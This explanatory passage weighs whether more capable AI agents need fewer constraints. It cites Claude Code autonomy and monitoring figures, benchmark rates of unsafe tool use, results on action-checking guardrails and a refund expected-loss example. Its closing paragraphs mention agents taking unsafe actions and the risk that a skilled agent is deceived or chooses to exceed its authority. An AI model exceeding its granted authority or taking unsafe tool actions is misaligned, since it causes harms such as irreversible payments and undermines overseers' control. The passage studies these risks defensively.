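Liu and colleagues expect that better agents will need less detailed workflows, because they will make fewer random mistakes. Anthropic argues that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled its success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it. Over the same period, the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

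Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they seem to have replaced approval with monitoring. Monitoring works well for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but not for payments, because the user may interrupt the agent only after it has sent the money.

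Geambasu and colleagues reject the idea that any model, "however capable", can reliably improvise complex plans in seconds. They argue that reliable software comes from rigorous design and testing, and that a talented programmer who skipped these steps would also produce fragile work. Their argument rests on the history of software, but a future model might do much of this design and testing itself before it acts.

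Measurements are mixed on whether stronger models need less constraint. *RAIL Guard* reports unsafe tool use in 16.8% of cases for GPT-5.3 and 8.0% for GPT-5.2, even though the newer model wrote less unsafe text, and suggests that training for coding tasks made the newer model more willing to act. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), safety instructions in the prompt barely helped the strongest models, while guardrails that checked actions helped all six models tested. However, the gain from these guardrails ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which gives some support to the view that stronger models need less help.

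The expected-loss formula shows why both sides can be right. Suppose a better model cuts the probability of a wrong refund from 0.002 to 0.0002. If the shop then lets the agent handle refunds ten times as large, the average loss stays at $10 per refund. If the agent also handles ten times as many refunds, the shop's total loss rises tenfold. Whether better models reduce the need for constraints depends partly on how much more their owners entrust to them.

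The choice also depends on what a constraint is for. Some constraints, such as a reminder to confirm that a date appears on the page, compensate for a lack of skill. A more capable agent can do without these, and a rigid plan may hold it back, since the share of requests that a library must cover to be worth using tends to rise as free agents improve. Other constraints, such as a cap on refunds, limit what the agent may do. These remain necessary as agents improve, because a skilled agent can still be deceived or choose to exceed its authority. Keeping them also does little harm if they rarely block legitimate work.
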